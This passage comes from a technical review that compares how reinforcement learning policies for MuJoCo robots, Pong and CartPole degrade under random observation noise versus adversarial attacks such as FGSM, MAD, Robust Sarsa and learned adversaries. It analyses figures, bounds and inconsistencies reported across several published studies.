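| HalfCheetah, SAC | 1,949 | 661 | 113 | −161 | −294 |
| Hopper, PPO | 465 | 187 | 136 | 112 | 95 |
| Hopper, SAC | 812 | 256 | 116 | 74 | 59 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 208 | 207 | 201 | 204 | 203 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 189 | 186 | 188 | 186 | 189 |

Satheesh and colleagues do not report clean returns in their tables, which makes these numbers hard to interpret. Their results for changed physics are a rough substitute. When they randomly rescaled HalfCheetah's physical parameters by up to 10%, DDPG scored 7,509, SAC 8,130 and PPO 1,468. If such changes do not help a policy on average, its clean return was at least that high. On that assumption, noise with σ = 0.1 reduced DDPG's return by at least 65% and SAC's by at least 76%. For PPO, the lower bound is only 13%.

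PPO's curve on HalfCheetah, like Recurrent PPO's on CartPole, is flatter because it starts much lower. Unlike Recurrent PPO, though, PPO overtakes the others, moving from last of the three at σ = 0.1 to first from σ = 0.2 onwards. By σ = 0.5, its 95% confidence interval no longer overlaps with theirs.

The PPO policy that Gu and colleagues tested had a far higher clean return than this one, but a lower return at σ = 0.1 (901 versus 1,280). The comparison is loose, because σ = 0.1 would represent a different amount of noise if the two groups scaled observations differently. Still, a high clean return on HalfCheetah evidently does not guarantee a high return under noise.

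Humanoid, a two-legged robot with a torso and arms, has the flattest curves in the study and the worst policies. PPO's AUDC of 0.98, calculated from σ = 0.1 upwards, misleadingly suggests near-perfect robustness. The SAC policy scored 189 at σ = 0.1 but 2,718 when random actions replaced a tenth of its own, so its performance must have collapsed somewhere below σ = 0.1, where Satheesh and colleagues did not test. From σ = 0.1 upwards, the curve only shows how much reward the robot collects before it falls over.

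Satheesh and colleagues use those random actions, which they call action noise, to model faulty actuators. With probability p, a uniformly random action replaces the policy's choice, so the noise isn't Gaussian. On HalfCheetah, SAC's return fell from 6,498 at p = 0.1 to 1,305 at p = 0.5. Because p is a probability and σ is a distance, p = 0.5 and σ = 0.5 are not the same amount of noise, even though they appear in matching columns.

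The study tested a method that trains the policy for the worst case in which the environment's transition probabilities differ from the simulator's by up to a set budget. The budget starts small and grows as the policy learns to handle it. The method improved most results under observation noise, but the claim that its advantage grows with the perturbation depends on whether the advantage is measured in points or percentages. For PPO on HalfCheetah, the method added 905 points at σ = 0.1 and 371 points at σ = 0.5. The percentage gain rose from 71% to 212% because the ordinary policy's return had dropped to 175. With SAC, the method's policies for Hopper and Walker2d scored slightly below the ordinary ones at σ = 0.5, although the confidence intervals overlap.

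### Training with noise, and memory

Policies trained on noisy observations seem to degrade less under noise. Rodić's highway-env curves are consistent with this, and Gu and colleagues found that PPO's return on HalfCheetah dropped fastest when the policy was trained without noise.

Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, found the opposite on another version of the pole and cart, in which the controller sets a force and must bring the cart to the centre of the track with the pole upright. Glossop trained PPO with several levels of white noise (random errors, independent from step to step) on the observations, and any noise in training reduced the reward to nearly zero. The policy trained without noise performed best under noise. Glossop tried longer training only for noise in the forces acting on the robot, and it did not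 help. Glossop suggests that the network may be too small to learn both the system and the noise.

These results are compatible if noisy training helps only when the policy can learn the task despite the noise. Balancing a pole anywhere on the track allows more error than holding it still at one point. None of the three studies tests this explanation directly.

The evidence on memory is just as mixed. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) tested goalkeeping policies for robot air hockey that had learned by imitating a stronger policy. The test added 5 mm of noise to the puck's visible position and hid the puck for 400 milliseconds. A policy with a simple linear memory saved 98.5% of shots, essentially the same as with exact positions. A policy with a GRU, a more elaborate memory similar to an LSTM, saved 92.9%, a drop of 3.9 percentage points. So memory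 need not reduce performance without noise as much as it did in Rodić's experiment, and the effect of the same noise depends on the kind of memory. But when the puck stayed visible, a less linear memory did better on one group of shots.

### Errors that do not average out

Besides white noise, Glossop tested the pole and cart with a constant error that began two steps into the episode and stayed. It reduced the reward far more than white noise did, and at smaller magnitudes. When Glossop applied an error to the observations for only two steps, it had no visible effect on any of the controllers, even when it was very large.

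Glossop's scores average the reward over the length of the run, so a higher score doesn't always mean better performance. SAC sometimes scored higher than the others under a constant error because it failed sooner, which left fewer steps to average over. This effect is too small to explain the difference between constant and independent errors, and that difference also appears in a quite different task.

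*Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) tested policies that fit two objects together with a single robot hand. The policies had trained with 1 cm of Gaussian noise in the estimated position of the parts. With 3 cm of noise, performance stayed above 60%. The experimenters then added a constant offset to the same noise, as a slightly misplaced camera would. In the syringe assembly task, larger offsets pushed performance below that of a baseline policy that ignored the position estimates and relied only on the hand's sense of its own position.

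## How an attack chooses its perturbations

Glossop's constant error and the misplaced camera did more harm than white noise, although nobody had designed either to hurt a particular policy. An attack searches the permitted set B(s) for perturbations that harm the policy. The harm may appear only many steps later, so most attacks optimise a simpler quantity that they can compute immediately. Six attacks recur in the measurements.

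| Attack | What it optimises | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | Makes the policy's top-ranked action less likely | The policy's gradients |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | The same, in several smaller steps | The policy's gradients |
| Critic-based attack | Triggers the action that a critic rates lowest | Gradients of the policy and of a critic |
| Maximal action difference (MAD) | Moves the action probabilities as far as possible | The policy's gradients |
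| Robust Sarsa (RS) | Triggers the action that a specially trained critic rates lowest | The policy's gradients, plus episodes with their rewards |
| Learned adversary | Lowers the reward over the rest of the episode | True observations, rewards and very many episodes, but no gradients |

### Attacks on one step at a time

FGSM is the cheapest. Goodfellow and colleagues devised it for image classifiers, and Huang and colleagues adapted it to policies. Let a* be the policy's top-ranked action in state s, and let J(s) = −log π(a*|s), which rises as a* becomes less likely. The gradient ∇J(s) gives the rate at which J changes with each number in the observation. The attack shifts every number by the full budget in the direction that raises J:

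s′ = s + ε · sign(∇J(s)).

For a policy with a linear score, this is the same shift that gave an attack its √(3d) advantage over uniform noise. For a real network, it is a guess based on the slope at one point. The attack also assumes that a* is a good action, so it could help a bad policy. DQN needs a small adjustment because tiny input changes usually don't change its chosen action, so the gradient is almost always zero. Huang and colleagues convert DQN's reward estimates into probabilities, but only to compute the attack.

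At ε = 0.001, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the shift is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image. Rounding to 8 bits would erase it, so the attacker has to change the numbers inside the program rather than the picture on the screen. An attacker who cannot read the policy's parameters can train a second policy for the same game and use its gradients instead. Huang and colleagues found that this makes the attack weaker but often still harmful.

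PGD repeats the calculation K times with smaller steps:

x₀ = s, and xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (ε/K) · sign(∇J(xₖ)).

Zhang and colleagues used this version against DQN, with K = 10. Versions with larger steps can push a reading outside the permitted set, so they need a projection that moves it back to the edge. With steps of ε/K, no reading can leave the set, but a reading changes by the full ε only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step.

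Neither method considers which action will replace a*. The critic-based attack, which Pattanaik and colleagues published in 2018, does. It uses a critic Q(s, a), which estimates the discounted return after taking action a in state s, and looks for the false observation x in B(s) that minimises

Q(s, π(x)).

The first argument of Q is the true state s because the action will take effect in that state. Zhang and colleagues found that the original version of the attack computed its gradient from Q(x, π(x)), which rates the action as if the false observation x were true.

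PPO's critic estimates only V(s), the value of a state, so some experimenters search for the observation with the lowest V. That observation may not change the policy's action. In CartPole, such an attack might exaggerate a 2-degree lean to the left into a 5-degree lean, which lowers the estimated value, but the policy still correctly pushes left.

MAD avoids critics altogether. It maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between π(·|s) and π(·|x). For a policy that draws its torques from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, this means maximising

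[μ(s) − μ(x)]ᵀ Σ⁻¹ [μ(s) − μ(x)].

The gradient alone can't move the search away from x = s, because the difference and its gradient are both zero there, so Zhang and colleagues add random noise to each step. MAD searches for the largest change in behaviour, which is not necessarily the most harmful one.

Robust Sarsa returns to the critic but trains a new one for the policy under attack. The experimenter runs the fixed policy, records what happens, and fits Q by minimising the sum over all recorded steps of

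[r + γQ(s⁺, a⁺) − Q(s, a)]² + λ · max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²,

where r is the reward, and s⁺ and a⁺ are the next state and action. The first term makes successive estimates consistent with the rewards. The second penalises a critic whose estimate jumps when the action barely changes, since such jumps would direct the attack towards actions that only look bad. The penalty usually helps, but not always. Against an ordinary PPO policy for Hopper, the attack left a return of 2,757 without it and 779 with it, whereas for Humanoid the version without it did more damage (716 against 1,036).

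### The worst case as a decision problem

All five methods choose each perturbation without planning the next. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call such attacks myopic. A myopic attack might choose a false reading that makes a robot waste one step over one that does no immediate harm but steers the robot towards a place from which it cannot recover.

Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper describes the full problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, which is an ordinary one plus a permitted set B(s) for every state. Let V(s) now be the discounted return that a fixed policy collects from state s under the strongest adversary. It satisfies the Bellman equation

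V(s) = min over s′ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|s′) Σ p(s⁺|s, a) [R(s, a, s⁺) + γV(s⁺)],

where the second sum runs over the possible next states s⁺. The policy acts on the false observation s′, while the environment moves on from the true state s. Because V(s⁺) is on the right-hand side, the minimum takes account of every later perturbation as well as the current one. To solve the equation, one starts with any guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least γ.

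Their smallest example has three states, A, B and C. In each state the policy can stay or move, and moving leads from A to B, B to C and C back to A. The policy earns 1 each time it moves out of A or stays in B or C. The best policy always does this and has a discounted return of 100 at γ = 0.99. An adversary that can report any state as any other reports A as B, and both B and C as A, so the policy always picks the wrong action and earns nothing. If the reports are random instead, with all three states equally likely, the Bellman equation without the minimum gives the same policy a return of about 56. A policy that ignores its observations and flips a coin gets 50 in every case.

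The adversary's task is a Markov decision process in which the action is the false observation, the reward is the negative of the policy's reward, and the fixed policy is part of the environment. Standard theory guarantees that a worst-case adversary exists and that it needs neither randomness nor memory. No such guarantee exists for a policy that must withstand its own worst adversary. In the three-state example, a policy that always stays gets 100 from B or C but 0 from A, and no policy can get at least 100 from both B and C and also more than 0 from A.

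Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had already formulated the attack this way and compared it with myopic methods on a 6 by 6 grid. The agent loses 1 per step until it reaches either of two opposite corners, and the attack can misreport its position by one cell. The optimal attack kept the agent from ever reaching a corner when it started from 27 of the 34 other cells. An attack modelled on Huang and colleagues' method did so from only 10, but one modelled on Pattanaik's, which aims for the worst-rated action, did so from 26. On this grid, then, good information about which action is worst helped the attack almost as much as planning ahead.

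### Learning the adversary

Solving the Bellman equation directly requires a small set of states and known transition probabilities, and neither is available for a walking robot. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead train a second neural network as the adversary. It receives the true state and outputs a shift, which the attack clips to the budget. The fixed policy acts on the shifted observation, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's reward. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO improves the adversary over many episodes.

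The method treats the policy as a black box, but the attacker must see true states and rewards and run the policy as often as necessary. A designer testing their own policy can easily do this, but an outsider usually can't.

Training may also fail to find the worst adversary, so Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings for each policy and reported the one that left the lowest return. For Robust Sarsa, they trained 30 critics. Trying many adversaries makes the search more thorough, but it slightly exaggerates the damage if the same episodes are used both to choose the strongest adversary and to score it. With 50 episodes per adversary and a standard deviation of 500 between episodes, the apparent strongest of 200 equally strong adversaries would seem to reduce the return by about 190 points more than it really does, which is small compared with losses of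 several thousand.

Attacking policies that take images as input is harder because the adversary has to choose many more numbers. For Hopper it chooses 11 at every step, but for the Pong policies of Huang and colleagues it would have to choose 28,224. Sun and colleagues split the task between a "director" and an "actor". The director, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses in which direction to move the action probabilities, of which an Atari game has at most 18. The actor then uses the policy's gradients to search for the false image that moves them furthest in that direction. Sun and colleagues prove that some worst-case adversary always pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in some direction, so searching only over directions does not rule out the strongest attack. The proof requires the actor to find the furthest point, which gradients do not guarantee. Because the actor needs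 the policy's gradients, the attack is also no longer black-box.

Russo and Proutiere simplified Pong by hand, reducing each frame to four numbers that give the positions of the ball and the two paddles. They let the adversary change one of these numbers by one pixel. After 500 episodes of training, the adversary had brought the policy close to the lowest possible score.

### A gridworld without a neural network

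Neural networks can respond erratically to tiny changes in their input, but an attack can also succeed against a policy that contains no network. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives an example in a gridworld, where an agent walks from a starting cell to a target. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Entering a trap gives a reward of −1 each time but does not end the episode. The policy is a table that lists the best action for every cell, so it is optimal when the observations are accurate.

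The adversary may report a neighbouring cell (up, down, left or right) in place of the true one. Suppose the agent is just to the left of a trap, and the correct move from the cell below is to go right. If the adversary reports the cell below, the agent walks into the trap. Further false reports can lead it out and back in again. The trained adversary repeated this indefinitely, so the undiscounted return fell without limit. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9, even a penalty at every step could not push the discounted return below −10.

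The table was correct for every cell, but it was vulnerable because neighbouring cells sometimes require different actions. A smoother network would not remove this weakness.

Zhang and colleagues did not test random noise here, but probability theory shows how its effect would differ from the adversary's. Suppose the noise has the same reach as the adversary, so that the agent observes either its true cell or one of the four neighbours, each with probability 1/5. If the agent can reach the target from anywhere in at most L steps when its observations are correct, then in any stretch of L steps it has at least a (1/5)^L chance of receiving only correct observations and arriving. The adversary prevents such a run, but under random noise one eventually occurs, so the agent reaches the target with probability one. It will enter traps along the way, perhaps many, but the expected number of entries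 is finite.

### Why memory can help against noise

A fixed source of noise makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process, because each true state produces observations with fixed probabilities and the policy has to act without seeing the state itself. The best policy for such a process generally depends on past observations, which help it estimate the current state. With Gaussian noise, for example, if the pole on the cart barely moves over four steps, the average of four readings has half the typical error of one.

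An adversary that no longer changes is also a fixed source of perturbations, even if they are far from random. Zhang and colleagues gave their gridworld and its frozen adversary to a program that solves small problems of this type. It produced a policy with only eight memory states that got close to the full reward. However, the adversary had learned to beat the old policy, and a new adversary trained against the eight-state policy might reduce its reward more.

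Results for neural networks with memory are less encouraging. Russo and Proutiere attacked DQN and a recurrent version of it with ε = 0.05. Memory reduced the average loss from 49.9% to 16.8% on MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. On CartPole, it reduced the loss only from 16.5% to 13.8%. They used only one recurrent policy per environment. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on four MuJoCo robots, PPO policies with an LSTM but no robust training still lost more than half their return on every robot.

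### What the bound on lost value assumes

Zhang and colleagues proved that an adversary can reduce the return by at most αD, where D is the largest change in the action probabilities that a permitted observation can cause. Calculating this limit requires finding D, but not searching for the worst adversary. The constant α grows roughly with 1/(1−γ)². One factor of 1/(1−γ) reflects the number of steps at which the adversary can interfere, about 100 when γ = 0.99, and the other reflects the future reward that each interference puts at risk.

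The published constant is slightly too small. The proof builds on an earlier theorem but drops a factor of 1/(1−γ) from the term for immediate reward. With that factor restored, α is 2/(1−γ)² times the largest reward. When γ = 0.99 and the largest reward is 1, α is 20,000 instead of the published 19,802.

The loss comes close to this limit in some environments, such as one that gives a reward of 1 per step until the first wrong action and −1 per step from then on. If false observations raise the chance of a wrong action from zero to 0.001% per step, the loss is 0.1998, and the corrected bound is 0.2. With a 1% chance per step, the discounted return drops from 100 to about −0.5.

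In most environments, though, the bound is very loose for at least three reasons:

- It treats every wrong action as irreversible, while a CartPole policy can correct most wrong pushes at the next step.
- It applies the D of the most sensitive state to every state, including when the policy hardly ever visits that one.
- DQN puts all its probability on one action, so D is 1 as soon as a permitted observation can change the action in a single state, which makes the bound uninformative.

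Russo and Proutiere's version of the bound replaces the theoretical maximum return with the policy's own highest value:

lost return ≤ 2D/(1−γ) × (R + γV_max),

where R is the largest reward and V_max is the largest value, ignoring sign, that the unperturbed policy has in any state. If points are rare and no value exceeds 2, the multiplier of D falls from 20,000 to 596. That is still far too large to predict a return, but the bound does support their advice to prefer smooth policies, whose actions vary gradually with the observation.

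### When the perturbations arrive

Kos and Song tested how much the timing of perturbations matters by attacking an A3C policy for Pong with FGSM at ε = 0.001. When they perturbed every tenth frame, about 125 times per episode, the attack was not very effective. They then perturbed a frame only if the policy's critic's value estimate for the unperturbed image was above 1.4, which suggests that the policy is about to win a point. This attack did far more damage with about 120 perturbations per episode. The paper reports the returns only in graphs, and the test covers a single game.

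Kos and Song conclude that an attacker can use the critic to find the crucial moments, which fits Kumar and colleagues' point about the approaching ball. But values tend to rise and fall gradually, so the critic probably selected runs of consecutive frames, while the fixed schedule never perturbed two frames in a row. The policy can often correct a single wrong move in the next frame, but several in succession can take the paddle out of reach of the ball. A schedule of randomly placed bursts would separate the effect of timing from the effect of perturbing consecutive frames.

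Another of their tests suggests that persistence matters. They computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame but kept applying it to the nine frames in between, and this worked as well as computing a new one for every frame.

### Counting changed actions

Some papers measure robustness by the share of actions that stay the same under attack. A related measure is the share that a verification program can certify, meaning that no permitted observation could change them. If the share is 100%, the return in those episodes cannot change, but a lower share is a surprisingly poor guide to return.

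Some changes of action are harmless. Pong has six actions but only three effects on the paddle, so an attack can change the action without changing how the paddle moves. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* that switching between actions with nearly equal estimated returns also does little harm, so their training method penalises a possible switch in proportion to how much worse the other action is.

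The share of actions changed also leaves out their timing. An attack that changes 2% of the actions in a full 500-step CartPole episode changes ten of them. Ten wrong pushes spread across the episode may do no lasting harm, but ten in a row will usually end it, since a cart pushed constantly in one direction drops its pole in about ten steps. The share is even less useful when a policy sets torques, because almost any perturbation changes every action slightly.

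Measuring the worst return exactly would require trying every sequence of actions the attack could trigger. Even an episode of 20 steps with three possible actions at each has about 3.5 billion sequences. Oikarinen and colleagues propose a shortcut called greedy worst-case reward. At each step, a verifier computes which actions a permitted observation might trigger, and the test executes the one the policy rates lowest. This takes a single pass through the episode. The result can be too high, because the action rated lowest now may not be the one that leads to the worst return. It can also be too low, because the verifier may include actions that no permitted observation would trigger.

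Greedy worst-case return can distinguish policies that the share of certified actions ranks in the wrong order. For example, two robustly trained Pong policies were tested at ε = 1/255. One had 95% of its actions certified by the verifier, but its greedy worst-case return was 2.45, compared with a clean return of 9.9. The other had only 75.5% of its actions certified but kept a perfect greedy worst-case return of 21.

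## Random noise and attacks measured in the same experiments

Testing noise and attacks on the same trained policy, at sizes chosen for comparison, removes many of the differences between separate studies. Kos and Song did this for Pong in 2017 and said they were the first to do so for a reinforcement learning policy. They trained an A3C policy until it reached the best possible score for several episodes, froze it, and then perturbed every frame with either random noise or FGSM.

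The random noise was uniform between 0 and β. It did little harm when β was 0.02 or less, and severe harm when β was 0.05 or more. FGSM attacks succeeded with ε between 0.001 and 0.005.

Kos and Song call attacks "an order of magnitude" more effective than noise in their introduction, but they write "orders" in their results. Their numbers fit the singular better. Noise becomes harmful somewhere between 0.02 and 0.05, which is 20 to 50 times the smaller attack ε (0.001) and 4 to 10 times the larger one (0.005). The plural would need a factor of at least 100. The real factor could be that large, since they report no attack below 0.001, but they did not measure it.

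This noise also brightens the picture. At β = 0.05 it raises the average pixel value by 0.025, which is 5 to 25 times as much as the attacks changed any pixel, while the random variation around that average has a standard deviation of only 0.014. The policy had never seen frames this bright in training, so the brightening may cause some of the damage. Noise drawn from −0.025 to 0.025 would have the same variation without brightening the picture. If that noise were less harmful, the attack's advantage would be larger than Kos and Song thought.

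### Eight policies from 2020

Zhang and colleagues made a much broader comparison in their 2020 paper. They trained PPO and DDPG policies without any protection against perturbations, then ran each policy for 50 episodes with no perturbation, 50 with random noise, and 50 with each of several attacks. Every perturbation of a given policy had the same l∞ budget. The table shows mean returns, with the lowest under any attack in the last column.

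| Policy | ε | Clean | Random noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 0.075 | 3,302 | 3,086 | 606 |
| Walker2d, DDPG | 0.05 | 1,870 | 1,828 | 790 |
| Ant, DDPG | 0.2 | 1,487 | 1,473 | 142 |
| InvertedPendulum, DDPG | 0.3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 |
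| Reacher, DDPG | 1.5 | −4.4 | −8.7 | −27.9 |

Noise never reduced a policy's return by more than 8%, while the strongest attack reduced it by between 58% and 91%. These figures exclude Reacher, where every return is negative and percentages mean little.

Humanoid's returns were higher under noise than in clean episodes, probably by chance. Their standard deviation was 1,074 in clean episodes and 87 under noise, which suggests that the robot fell early in a few of the 50 clean episodes and in none of the noisy ones.

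InvertedPendulum is MuJoCo's version of the cart-pole task. The policy's input is only four numbers, so if the policy is linear, an attack should change its action only about 3.5 times as much as uniform noise does. The policy kept its perfect return under noise but lost 91% of it under the Robust Sarsa attack. A policy that balances a pole can correct errors up to some size, and errors 3.5 times as large may exceed that limit, especially if they keep pushing the pole in the same direction.

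The damage to the same policy also depended on the attack. The critic-based attack, MAD, and a hybrid of MAD and Robust Sarsa all left it with 1,000 points, exactly as noise did. Noise, the critic-based attack and MAD each left PPO on Walker2d within 4% of its clean return, but Robust Sarsa reduced that return by 80%. Without Robust Sarsa, the paper would have found that attacks were no worse than noise for either policy.

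### Uniform noise against a learned adversary

Zhang and colleagues added the learned adversary in their 2021 paper, where they state that their random noise is uniform. They trained 21 PPO policies for each robot, ranked them by their lowest return under noise and three attacks, and kept the median one. They then tested only that policy against the 100 to 200 learned adversaries. Each result again comes from 50 episodes.

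| Robot | ε | Clean | Uniform noise | Learned adversary | Loss under noise | Loss under adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 | 34% | 80% |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 | 33% | 76% |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 | 7% | 115% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 | 23% | 109% |

The adversary reduced Ant's score by about 15 times as many points as noise did. For HalfCheetah the ratio was about 5, and for the other two it was a little over 2. Ant has by far the most readings, 111, so the square-root-of-dimension argument predicts the widest gap there. But HalfCheetah and Walker2d both have 17 readings, and their ratios differ by a factor of two. Their budgets, ε, also differ, so the difference in ratios could come from the robot, ε, or both.

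The robots failed in different ways, which the averages don't show. HalfCheetah's returns had a standard deviation of only 98 without noise but 1,378 with it, apparently because noise left some episodes almost intact and ruined others. Hopper's returns under the learned adversary had a standard deviation of just 9, so the robot must have failed in nearly the same way every time. An average loss of 23% may mean that a robot runs normally most of the time and occasionally fails outright, rather than that it always runs 23% slower.

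Zhang and colleagues also tested PPO policies with an LSTM, and these lost a smaller share of their return to noise on all four robots.

| Robot | Noise, no memory | Noise, LSTM | Strongest attack, no memory | Strongest attack, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 34% | 21% | 80% | 74% |
| Walker2d | 33% | 7% | 76% | 55% |
| Ant | 7% | 4% | 115% | 109% |
| HalfCheetah | 23% | 4% | 109% | 116% |

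This is expected if the LSTM averages out independent errors, which it cannot do with errors that an adversary coordinates. The evidence is thin, though, because each entry describes only one policy, and on Walker2d the LSTM policy also had a much lower clean return, 2,785 against 4,472.

### How a policy loses more than everything

A loss of 115% sounds like a mistake. The percentage is the drop in return divided by the clean return, so for HalfCheetah it is

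[7,117 − (−660)] ÷ 7,117 = 109%.

The robot earns reward for moving forward and loses it for moving backward. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, HalfCheetah and Ant nearly stopped and kept less than a tenth of their clean return. The learned adversary made them move backward, and their returns became negative.

Hopper and Walker2d have little opportunity to score below zero, because their episodes end when the robot falls and they earn a bonus for every step before that. Even under a very effective attack, Hopper still finishes with a few hundred points. The adversary's 80% reduction on Hopper and 109% reduction on HalfCheetah may both be about as bad as that robot can do, so these figures don't show that Hopper resists attacks better.

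The percentages also depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. A HalfCheetah episode always lasts 1,000 steps. If the designers had added 1 point to the reward at every step, the best behaviour would be the same, but the clean return would be 8,117, the attacked return 340, and the loss 96%. The attack would still reduce the return by 7,777 points. Dividing the points lost to the attack by the points lost to noise avoids this problem, although that ratio becomes unstable when noise has almost no effect on the return.

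### Attacks that do less harm than noise

In the 2021 paper, the policy scored 3,424 points on Walker2d under the critic-based attack and 3,007 under uniform noise. On HalfCheetah, the scores were 5,761 and 5,486. The attack was no more damaging than uniform noise within the same limits, even though it uses the policy's parameters and computes gradients at every step.

Sampling error could account for the order in each pair, since the Walker2d difference of 417 points is about 1.7 standard errors and the HalfCheetah difference of 275 is about 1.4. But it cannot explain why the critic-based attack was much weaker than the learned adversary, which left the same two policies with 1,086 and −660 points.

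The attack is weak against PPO because PPO's critic rates only states, whereas DDPG's critic rates actions. On Ant, the same kind of attack removed 87% of DDPG's return in the 2020 experiments, but only 13% of PPO's. The attack budgets differed slightly (0.2 and 0.15), but the gap between the results is far too large for that to be the main reason.

A third case is the Snooping attack, which Inkawhich and colleagues published in 2019 for attackers who cannot read the policy's parameters. In the version Zhang and colleagues used, the attacker records 100 episodes, trains a second network to imitate the policy, runs MAD on the imitation, and feeds the resulting observations to the real policy. The Hopper policy scored 2,234 points under this attack and 2,101 under noise. I would not rely on the 2,234 figure, because the paper lists the same mean and standard deviation (1,103) for the LSTM policy,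 so one of the two entries is probably a copying error.

The best possible attack does at least as much harm as uniform noise within the same budget. The attack used in an experiment may be weaker than the best one, so the measured gap between attack and noise is a lower limit on the real gap. With a poor attack, the measured gap can be zero or negative.

### Two results for one Hopper

The two papers appear to test the same Hopper policy. Its clean return is 3,167.6 in the 2020 paper and 3,167 in the 2021 paper, with standard deviations of 541.6 and 542. The returns were 779 and 794 under the Robust Sarsa attack, and 1,505 and 1,410 under the MAD attack. These differences are no larger than chance would produce in 50 episodes. But under random noise with the same ε, the returns differed much more, at 2,915 and 2,101.

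The 814-point difference is more than five times its standard error of about 148 points, so sampling error does not explain it. The 2020 paper's appendix on attacks does not explain it either, because it describes the critic-based attack, MAD, Robust Sarsa and the hybrid in detail but omits the random noise. The 2021 paper adds only that the noise is "uniform".

One possible explanation is that the noise changed. One experiment may have drawn errors uniformly from −ε to ε, while the other always used −ε or ε. Both kinds of noise would stay within the budget, but the second would have a root mean square 1.73 times as large. A change like this would fit the results for a robustly trained Hopper policy that also seems to appear in both papers. Its return under noise fell from 3,709 to 2,710, while its clean return stayed at about 3,705. But a change in some other part of the test could also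 have caused the drop.

With the 2021 figure for noise, the learned adversary lowers this Hopper's score by 2.4 times as many points as noise does, compared with 10 times as many with the 2020 figure.

It also casts doubt on the Walker2d comparison, where noise reduced returns by 3% in one paper and 33% in the other. The clean returns show that the two papers tested different policies, so the gap could come from the policy, the noise or both. The 2020 paper has box plots of at least 15 PPO policies per robot, but they cover only clean returns and returns under the strongest attack, so they don't show how much policies vary under noise.

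### The comparison repeated in 2025

These experiments are now several years old, but Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, using the same four robots and budgets and adding SAC. They report results for the policy from the median training run, over 20 episodes per condition. Besides uniform noise, MAD and Robust Sarsa, they tested four learned adversaries and an attack on the policy's critic. Two of the adversaries used Zhang and colleagues' design and two used Sun and colleagues' director and actor, each trained with either PPO or SAC. A negative loss in the table means the return went up.

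| Robot and algorithm | Clean | Uniform noise | Strongest attack | Loss under noise | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,018 | 3,122 | 871 | −3% | 71% |
| Hopper, SAC | 3,199 | 3,213 | 2,979 | 0% | 7% |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3,895 | 3,953 | 540 | −1% | 86% |
| Walker2d, SAC | 5,866 | 5,601 | 337 | 5% | 94% |
| Ant, PPO | 5,628 | 5,586 | −404 | 1% | 107% |
| Ant, SAC | 6,583 | 996 | −1,953 | 85% | 130% |
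| HalfCheetah, PPO | 5,917 | 5,674 | −128 | 4% | 102% |
| HalfCheetah, SAC | 10,985 | 6,411 | −51 | 42% | 100% |

In 2025, PPO lost at most 4% to noise and at least 71% to the strongest attack, an even wider gap than in 2021. Nakanishi and colleagues used the LSTM version of PPO where the published code offered one, so the LSTM policies from 2021 are probably the fairer comparison. Those policies lost 4% to noise on Ant and HalfCheetah and 7% on Walker2d, close to the 2025 results. Hopper is again the exception, with a 21% loss in 2021 and none in 2025. This suggests that the large 2021 loss on Hopper came from something particular to that test rather than from the robot.

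SAC breaks the pattern on both Ant and Hopper. Uniform noise alone removed 85% of its return on Ant, while the strongest attack removed only 7% on Hopper. Testing SAC on just one of these tasks could therefore have led to the conclusion that random noise is devastating, from Ant, or that attacks hardly matter, from Hopper.

The Ant results also fit poorly with the dimension argument. Independent errors across 111 readings should mostly cancel, and they apparently did for PPO, but not for SAC on the same robot with the same ε. The attack reduced SAC's return by only 1.5 times as many points as noise did, partly because noise left so little return to lose. This ratio has to be small when ε is large enough for noise alone to ruin the policy, and there is no damage to compare when ε is close to zero. Each row in these tables gives the gap at one budget, and it could be wider or narrower at another.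 The 2020 paper shows PPO's returns under noise and attacks at several budgets, but only in graphs.

On Walker2d, the standard deviation of SAC's returns rose from 47 without noise to 1,086 with it. One fall in 20 episodes would produce a similar spread. If 19 episodes earned 5,866 and one earned about 570, the mean would be 5,601 and the standard deviation close to 1,200. The 5% loss may therefore reflect a 5% chance of falling over, which 20 episodes can estimate only crudely. On HalfCheetah, SAC's standard deviation under noise was 273, so the noise must have slowed the robot in practically every episode.

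### The attack column depends on tuning

Uniform noise has only one setting to choose, ε, while a learned adversary has many more, and these can greatly affect the result. Nakanishi and colleagues trained an adversary of Zhang and colleagues' design against the PPO policy for Hopper. The policy scored 2,828 points when the adversary was trained with SAC, a loss of 6%, and 871 when it was trained with PPO, a loss of 71%. On Walker2d, the adversary trained with SAC did more damage, reducing the score to 540 points, compared with 1,961 for the one trained with PPO.

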